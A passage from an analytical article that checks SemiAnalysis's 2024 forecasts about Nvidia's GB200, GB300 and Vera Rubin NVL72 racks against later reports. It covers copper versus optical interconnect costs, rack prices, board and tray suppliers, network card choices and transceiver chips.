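Nvidia has also kept the design. Its next rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, doubles the speed of NVLink with the same number of backplane cables and connectors, according to Chu and colleagues. Each pair of wires carries signals in both directions at once, and the electronics at each end subtract their own outgoing signal to recover the incoming one. Doubling the cables to about 10,000 instead would have made the rack harder to build and more likely to fail. But Nvidia removed the flyover cables that carried NVLink signals inside the switch trays, along with the cables in the compute trays,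 which workers could easily damage during assembly. Amphenol lost some cable sales, but it supplies the connectors that replaced the cables in the compute trays.

The case for copper looks weaker on reliability. Patel and colleagues had called copper cheaper and more reliable than transceivers. A year later, Patel and Nishball (2025) wrote in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that the backplane was "still not that reliable" even after long testing, and that operators lacked good tools for finding faults. At that point nobody had completed a large training run on GB200 NVL72, partly because the software was immature. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) reported in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that Nvidia had put a lot of work into fixing the backplane by July 2026.

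The parts bill understates what copper cost. A rack worth millions of dollars earns nothing while engineers look for a bad connection, and the 2024 calculation leaves out that lost revenue. This doesn't prove that optics would have been better, since nobody built an optical version to compare.

### Linking 576 GPUs

Nvidia had also said that NVLink could join 576 Blackwell GPUs. Patel and colleagues expected "basically no customers" to buy this version, called NVL576, because of the optics.

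Patel and colleagues thought the system would combine 16 racks of 36 GPUs. The GPUs would connect over copper to 288 switch chips in the same racks, and those would connect to another 144 switch chips in separate racks, too far away for copper. They estimated that the additional parts would cost over $5.6 million, or $9,700 per GPU. If Nvidia took a 75% margin, customers would pay $38,800 more per GPU. They thought the cost was "basically untenable" even if Nvidia made no profit on the links.

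Most of that cost can be calculated from the earlier figures. The 288 switch chips would each send 14,400 gigabits per second to the second layer, which takes 2,592 links and 5,184 transceivers. At $850 each, the transceivers would cost $4.4 million. They would also draw about 156 kilowatts, more than an entire NVL72.

The forecast seems to have been right. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues named only NVL72 and NVL36x2 as the rack versions Nvidia had offered for Blackwell. Nvidia's previous attempt at a large GPU group, a 256-GPU system from the H100 generation, never shipped either, and Patel and colleagues blame transceiver costs for that too.

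Going beyond 72 GPUs has remained difficult. Kyber, Nvidia's planned successor to the current rack design, is meant for a later GPU, Rubin Ultra. In July 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relayed a SemiAnalysis report that the delay was caused by problems with the midplane, a large circuit board that connects the rack's parts. Nvidia had also dropped a stopgap after customers objected. This supports the view that larger groups are hard to build, but the midplane problems involve manufacturing and signal quality, whereas the obstacle SemiAnalysis described in 2024 was the expense of NVL576. Because the report also comes from SemiAnalysis, it doesn't independently support the firm's earlier judgement.

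### Next to the price of a whole rack

In August 2025, Patel and Nishball put the price of a GB200 NVL72 at $3.1 million for a typical hyperscaler, or about $43,000 per GPU. Storage, outside networking and other items brought the total to about $3.9 million. 3DTested's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* gives a similar range of $2.8 million to $3.4 million for the GB200.

The next table compares the cabling figures with the $3.1 million. The NVL576 row shows the additional cost for each 72 of its GPUs.

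| For 72 GPUs | Cost to Nvidia | Price at 75% margin | Price as a share of $3.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 copper, upper limit | $108,000 | $432,000 | 14% |
| Investors' copper estimate | $216,000 | $864,000 | 28% |
| Optical transceivers | $550,800 | $2.2 million | 71% |
| NVL576 additions | $700,000 | $2.8 million | 90% |

The amount in dispute over copper, at cost, was at most 7% of the rack's price. That is small for a customer but large for anyone valuing a connector company. The choice between copper and optics mattered far more, because transceivers would have added about 18% to the price even if Nvidia made no profit on them, minus the cost of the copper they replaced.

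Prices for the later GB300 rack are less consistent. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent* reports a May 2026 Morgan Stanley estimate of about $4 million for the GB300 rack and $7.8 million for its Vera Rubin successor. Wallstreetcn's *Not Just Memory, Nearly All Components Are Seeing Price Hikes* (2026) names the analyst as Howard Kao and says these are prices from the manufacturers that assemble the racks. 3DTested's source, however, quoted $6 million to $6.5 million for a GB300 rack. In Morgan Stanley's breakdown, the GPUs account for about $2.5 million of the GB300 rack, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. That leaves about $1.5 million for everything else, including the CPUs, switches, cooling and copper, which is less than the $2.2 million for optical NVLink alone.

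SemiAnalysis's later work measures the full cost of owning a rack, including electricity and the datacentre. Ibarra and colleagues put it at $1.84 per GPU-hour for GB200, $2.36 for GB300 and $3.57 for Vera Rubin. Transceivers priced at $2.2 million would add about 87 cents to each GB200 GPU-hour, before the electricity to run them, if spread over four years of continuous use, the period SemiAnalysis uses for hardware costs. At Nvidia's own cost, they would add 22 cents.

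## Which suppliers and manufacturers did the report expect to gain?

Besides the makers of copper cables and connectors, Patel and colleagues expected gains for Eoptolink, which makes transceivers, and for Broadcom, which makes signal-processing chips for them. They also thought traders were too pessimistic about Astera Labs, whose chips carry signals between the parts of a server. These forecasts are in the free part of the July 2024 article, while the list of firms that assemble the racks is in the paid part. SemiAnalysis described those firms' roles in the free parts of two later articles, published in December 2024 and February 2026.

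### Who buys what

Manufacturers build a rack in three stages. One factory solders the chips onto circuit boards. A second fits the boards into trays, along with network cards, cold plates and cables, and a third installs the trays in the rack. One company may do all three.

For GB200, Nvidia sells the Bianca board with the GPUs, CPU, CPU memory and voltage regulators already on it. Patel and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that Nvidia also supplies the switch trays and the backplane. An ODM buys the boards from Nvidia, builds the trays and rack around them, and sells the rack to a cloud company. Most of what the cloud company can choose is in the front half of the compute tray, which holds the network cards, storage, power distribution and management chips.

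Arnold and Bowman list ten secondary boards in Nvidia's standard compute tray. Meta chose to use none of them unchanged in its racks, replacing three with its own designs, adapting two and leaving out five. It kept Nvidia's switches and cable cartridges, which are the same in every NVL72.

Hyperscalers normally shop around for everything in a server, including the screws, but Patel and colleagues said Nvidia's tight schedule and the new cooling and power systems left them little room to change GB200.

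### Who built the racks?

According to the December 2024 article, only Wistron, a Taiwanese manufacturer, and FII, a Foxconn subsidiary, could make the Bianca board. Chu and colleagues still named Wistron and Foxconn as the main board suppliers in February 2026. Many more companies made the trays, because they could buy finished boards from Nvidia.

Racks began shipping at the end of March 2025. The Financial Times named Foxconn, Inventec, Dell and Wistron among the suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*. Smaller manufacturers also built racks. In November 2026 foreign media found a GB300 rack in a Shanghai datacentre, which raised questions about US export controls. Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer as a sample in late 2025, with American approval, according to DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中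 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026).

Foxconn is the largest of these manufacturers. In late 2025, it said it had 40% of the AI server market, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Supplier Foxconn Posts Record Q3 Profit as AI Fuels Growth*. Its cumulative AI server revenue had reached NT$1 trillion, or about $33 billion, by the end of September 2025 (*Apple and Nvidia supplier Foxconn profit beats estimates on AI server boom*). Fortune (2026) reported in July that Foxconn's quarterly sales had risen 40%.

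Foxconn also builds servers around other companies' chips, so none of these figures is a count of Nvidia racks. If its share of Nvidia's racks was also 40%, it was building about 400 of the 1,000 a week that Nvidia reported in August 2025. The true number may be higher, because Business Recorder (2025) calls Foxconn Nvidia's biggest server maker.

Orders have since grown. Saleem (2026), in *SpaceX Awards Foxconn A Part In A Huge $52 Billion Order*, reported that SpaceX had ordered 13,000 GB300 racks at $4 million each and given part of the work to Foxconn. If Saleem is right, this order equals 13 weeks of Nvidia's entire output at its mid-2025 rate.

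### The board that Nvidia dropped

In December 2024, Patel and colleagues forecast that with GB300, Nvidia would stop selling a complete board and instead put each GPU on a removable module that plugs into a socket. Customers would buy most of the other parts themselves.

| Part | GB200 | Forecast for GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | On Nvidia's board | From Nvidia, on a removable module |
| Grace CPU | On Nvidia's board | From Nvidia, as a separate chip |
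| CPU memory | Soldered to Nvidia's board | Bought by the customer as modules, mainly from Micron |
| Voltage regulators | On Nvidia's board | Some on the GPU module, many bought by the customer or manufacturer |
| Switch trays and backplane | From Nvidia | From Nvidia |

More manufacturers could then make the main board, so Patel and colleagues called Wistron the "biggest loser" among the ODMs. Foxconn would also lose board work but would make up for it as the only manufacturer of the new GPU module and its socket. They also expected Monolithic Power Systems, which makes voltage regulators, to lose market share. Its stock fell more than 37% in the month after SemiAnalysis told clients this, and SemiAnalysis attributed the fall to its own research.

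The new board never shipped in GB300. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had dropped a board called Cordelia and gone back to Bianca after two suppliers had trouble installing it, according to Tom's Hardware. Wccftech reported that the investment bank KeyBanc thought the socket was weakening the signal. KeyBanc also said Nvidia had intended the socket to bring in more suppliers and make repairs easier, which closely matches SemiAnalysis's description. By keeping Bianca, Nvidia gave up the ability to replace a single faulty GPU.

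Consistent with this account, Nvidia said in May 2025 that GB300 would have the same electrical and mechanical specifications as GB200, so that manufacturers could switch over easily. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues also described Bianca as the board in both GB200 and GB300, in effect correcting SemiAnalysis's forecast. A 2025 Tom's Hardware article reported that Nvidia was keeping the GB200 motherboard, but still repeated SemiAnalysis's forecast of a modular one.

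SemiAnalysis was probably describing a real plan that Nvidia later abandoned. But Patel and colleagues presented it as settled and named Wistron as the loser, and Wistron kept its place. In July 2026, Wistron opened a factory in Texas that cost nearly $700 million and began mass production of the first American-made GB300 boards, according to Lee (2026) in *Wistron launches first US-made Nvidia GB300 compute baseboard*. The mistake affected a large part of the market, since Nvidia said on its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held in November 2025, that GB300 had overtaken GB200 and made up about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue.

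Vera Rubin, the next generation, departs further from the forecast. Nvidia buys the CPU memory itself, and customers can redesign only a few modules, which must fit Nvidia's dimensions. Chu and colleagues name only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron as having automated production lines for Vera Rubin compute trays. Smaller manufacturers can buy trays from those three or assemble their own by hand.

### The network cards

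A GB200 rack needs two main kinds of network card. Back-end cards carry traffic between GPUs in different racks, while front-end cards connect the rack to storage and the internet. In the free part of the July 2024 article, Patel and colleagues predicted which cards the largest customers would choose.

| Forecast in July 2024 | What happened | Who reported the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's faster ConnectX-8 card arrives from the second quarter of 2025 | Nvidia cancelled it for GB200 and offered it with GB300 | SemiAnalysis |
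| Google gives up its own back-end card | It did | SemiAnalysis |
| Amazon keeps its own back-end card | It did for GB200, but many of its GB300 racks use ConnectX-8 | Amazon for GB200, SemiAnalysis for GB300 |
| Oracle is the only major buyer of BlueField-3 for the front end | Most hyperscalers use their own front-end cards | SemiAnalysis |

ConnectX-8 carries 800 gigabits per second, twice as much as the ConnectX-7 cards in the first GB200 racks. Patel and colleagues later said that Nvidia had cancelled ConnectX-8 for GB200 because it would have complicated the launch. Nvidia had also decided not to enable the latest version of PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a computer's processors and its cards, on the Bianca board. Meta's slides from August 2025 are consistent with this, as its GB200 racks use ConnectX-7 and so needed two cards for each GPU.

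The slower cards also made the network awkward to build. Engineers often connect the first GPU in every tray to one switch, the second GPU to another, and so on, which shortens the path between matching GPUs. A rack has 18 trays, so each switch needs 18 ports for the GPUs and another 18 for the rest of the network. That uses only 36 of the 64 ports on Nvidia's Quantum-2 switch, but adding a second group of GPUs would require 72. To use every port, an operator had to abandon this arrangement and spread the 288 GPUs of four racks over nine switches. Nvidia's 144-port switch, designed for ConnectX-8, avoids the problem, although Nvidia also had a newer switch that worked with ConnectX-7.

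Google had long used custom back-end cards from suppliers such as Intel. Patel and colleagues expected it to buy ConnectX-8 instead, because fitting its own cards would delay its racks. In December 2024 they said Google had dropped its own card. Nvidia had cancelled ConnectX-8 for GB200 by then, so Google's first racks presumably used ConnectX-7. They also said Meta had given up on buying cards from both Broadcom and Nvidia. Meta's slides support this, as they list only ConnectX-7 as a back-end card.

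BlueField-3 is a network card with its own processor, which takes over networking and storage work from the main CPU. Nvidia's standard design has two in each compute tray, giving every GPU 200 gigabits per second of front-end bandwidth, compared with 25 to 50 in the best H100 servers. Patel and colleagues thought that few customers would pay for so much bandwidth, and that Nvidia had designed for the worst case to sell more equipment. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already had their own front-end cards. The AI company xAI had bought many BlueField-3 cards, but it used them as ordinary back-end cards because Nvidia's first Spectrum-X Ethernet network required BlueField-3.

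In February 2026 Chu and colleagues reported that most hyperscalers were using their own cards instead of BlueField-3. They expected CoreWeave and smaller cloud companies to be the main buyers of its successor. Patel and colleagues were less accurate about bandwidth, at least for Meta. They had expected most firms to settle for 200 gigabits per second per tray, or 50 per GPU, but Arnold and Bowman list 200 per GPU, the same as in Nvidia's standard design.

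### Amazon's own card

Amazon needed an adapter to use its own cards. The adapter splits the connectors on top of the Bianca board into eight cable sockets, and cables run from these to the air-cooled cards at the front of the taller tray.

Amazon had to add separate PCIe switch chips, which let the CPU, GPUs, network cards and storage exchange data over shared connections. Broadcom and Astera Labs make these chips. In August 2024, Patel and colleagues said Amazon was the only GB200 customer using its own back-end network cards, and that the extra chips increased cost and power draw.

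Amazon confirmed the main part of the forecast when it launched its GB200 service. AWS's *New Amazon EC2 P6e-GB200 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs* lists 28,800 gigabits per second for 72 GPUs over Amazon's own network, or 400 per GPU, as SemiAnalysis had predicted. The cards may have differed from the forecast, though. SemiAnalysis had expected one 400-gigabit card per GPU, but in December 2024 it described Amazon's cards as 200-gigabit, so each GPU would need two.

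SemiAnalysis thought Amazon had made a poor choice, with a higher total cost than Nvidia's standard design. It expected GB300 to solve the problem by letting Amazon design its own water-cooled main board, but that forecast relied on the board that Nvidia dropped. Amazon instead used ConnectX-8 in many of its GB300 racks, according to Chu and colleagues.

### Was the market wrong about Astera Labs?

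Astera Labs was known for retimers, chips that receive a weakened signal and send out a clean copy. Earlier Nvidia servers used them, but Nvidia's standard GB200 design has none, because the CPU and GPUs share a board. As of July 2024, short sellers had borrowed and sold about 35% of Astera's freely traded shares, hoping to buy them back for less.

Patel and colleagues thought most of these traders had looked only at the standard design. Custom racks such as Amazon's would need PCIe switches, which Astera could supply. Amazon's own AI chip, Trainium 2, also used a lot of Astera's retimers, and that demand didn't depend on GB200.

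The engineering part of this argument was sound. Amazon did use its own cards, and in December 2024 SemiAnalysis named Astera as the supplier of PCIe switches in Amazon's design. Nvidia did not shut Astera out either, and in May 2025 named it as a partner in NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets other firms connect their own chips to NVLink.

But the GB200 opportunity depended on a single customer. Amazon's use of ConnectX-8 in GB300 probably reduced that opportunity, because those cards have their own PCIe switches. Astera's total sales also include Trainium-related sales, so they are a poor test of the argument, and the traders could have lost money on the shares even if they were right about Nvidia's racks.

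### Transceivers and their chips

ConnectX-8 also needs faster transceivers because it gives each GPU 800 gigabits per second instead of 400. The simplest upgrade would have kept the cheaper type of laser used for short links, but Patel and colleagues said a fast enough version was still 9 to 18 months away. Suppliers therefore had to switch to different types of laser and fibre. Because ConnectX-8 was cancelled for GB200, most of this change had to wait for GB300.

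Fabrinet and Innolight had made the vast majority of Nvidia's transceivers. Patel and colleagues expected Eoptolink to join them, but saw a bigger change in digital signal processors (DSPs), the chips that clean up the signal inside a transceiver. Marvell had supplied all the DSPs for Nvidia's H100 generation, but Innolight and Eoptolink were planning to buy large numbers from Broadcom.

Nvidia had also designed its own DSP, but Patel and colleagues did not expect it to reach volume production soon, because it used too much power. A DSP has one set of circuits facing the network card and another facing the optics, and designers normally tune each set for its job. Nvidia had used nearly the same long-range circuits on both sides, which produced too much heat for a transceiver that already ran hot.

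The free part of the report forecasts only the direction of change, not each supplier's share. Nvidia's results can't show which suppliers gained, because its networking revenue also includes switches and NVLink. That revenue reached $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, up 162% from a year earlier. In a market growing that fast, Marvell could lose some of its share to Broadcom and still sell more chips.

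By February 2026, Chu and colleagues expected some Vera Rubin customers to use switches with built-in optics, which cut spending on transceivers by about 75% in the networks they modelled. They also expected Meta and xAI to replace other transceivers with copper cables that contain signal-processing chips.

One of the 2024 calculations about transceivers contains a mistake. Nvidia offered a version of ConnectX-8, called Cedar-8, that sends the traffic of two GPUs through one twin-port transceiver instead of two single-port ones. Patel and colleagues say a single-port transceiver costs about 35% less than a twin-port one, and that Cedar-8 would therefore save 30%. If the twin-port version costs $100, the single-port version costs $65:

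- Two single-port transceivers: 2 × $65 = $130
- One twin-port transceiver: $100
- Saving: $30 ÷ $130 = 23%

SemiAnalysis appears to have divided the $30 by the new price instead of the old one. At its price of $850 for a twin-port transceiver of this speed, a compute tray would save $510 and an 18-tray rack about $9,200. The error has little effect on its forecasts, because it expected most firms to avoid Cedar-8. Cedar-8 puts twice as much bandwidth through each socket, which makes the transceiver harder to cool.
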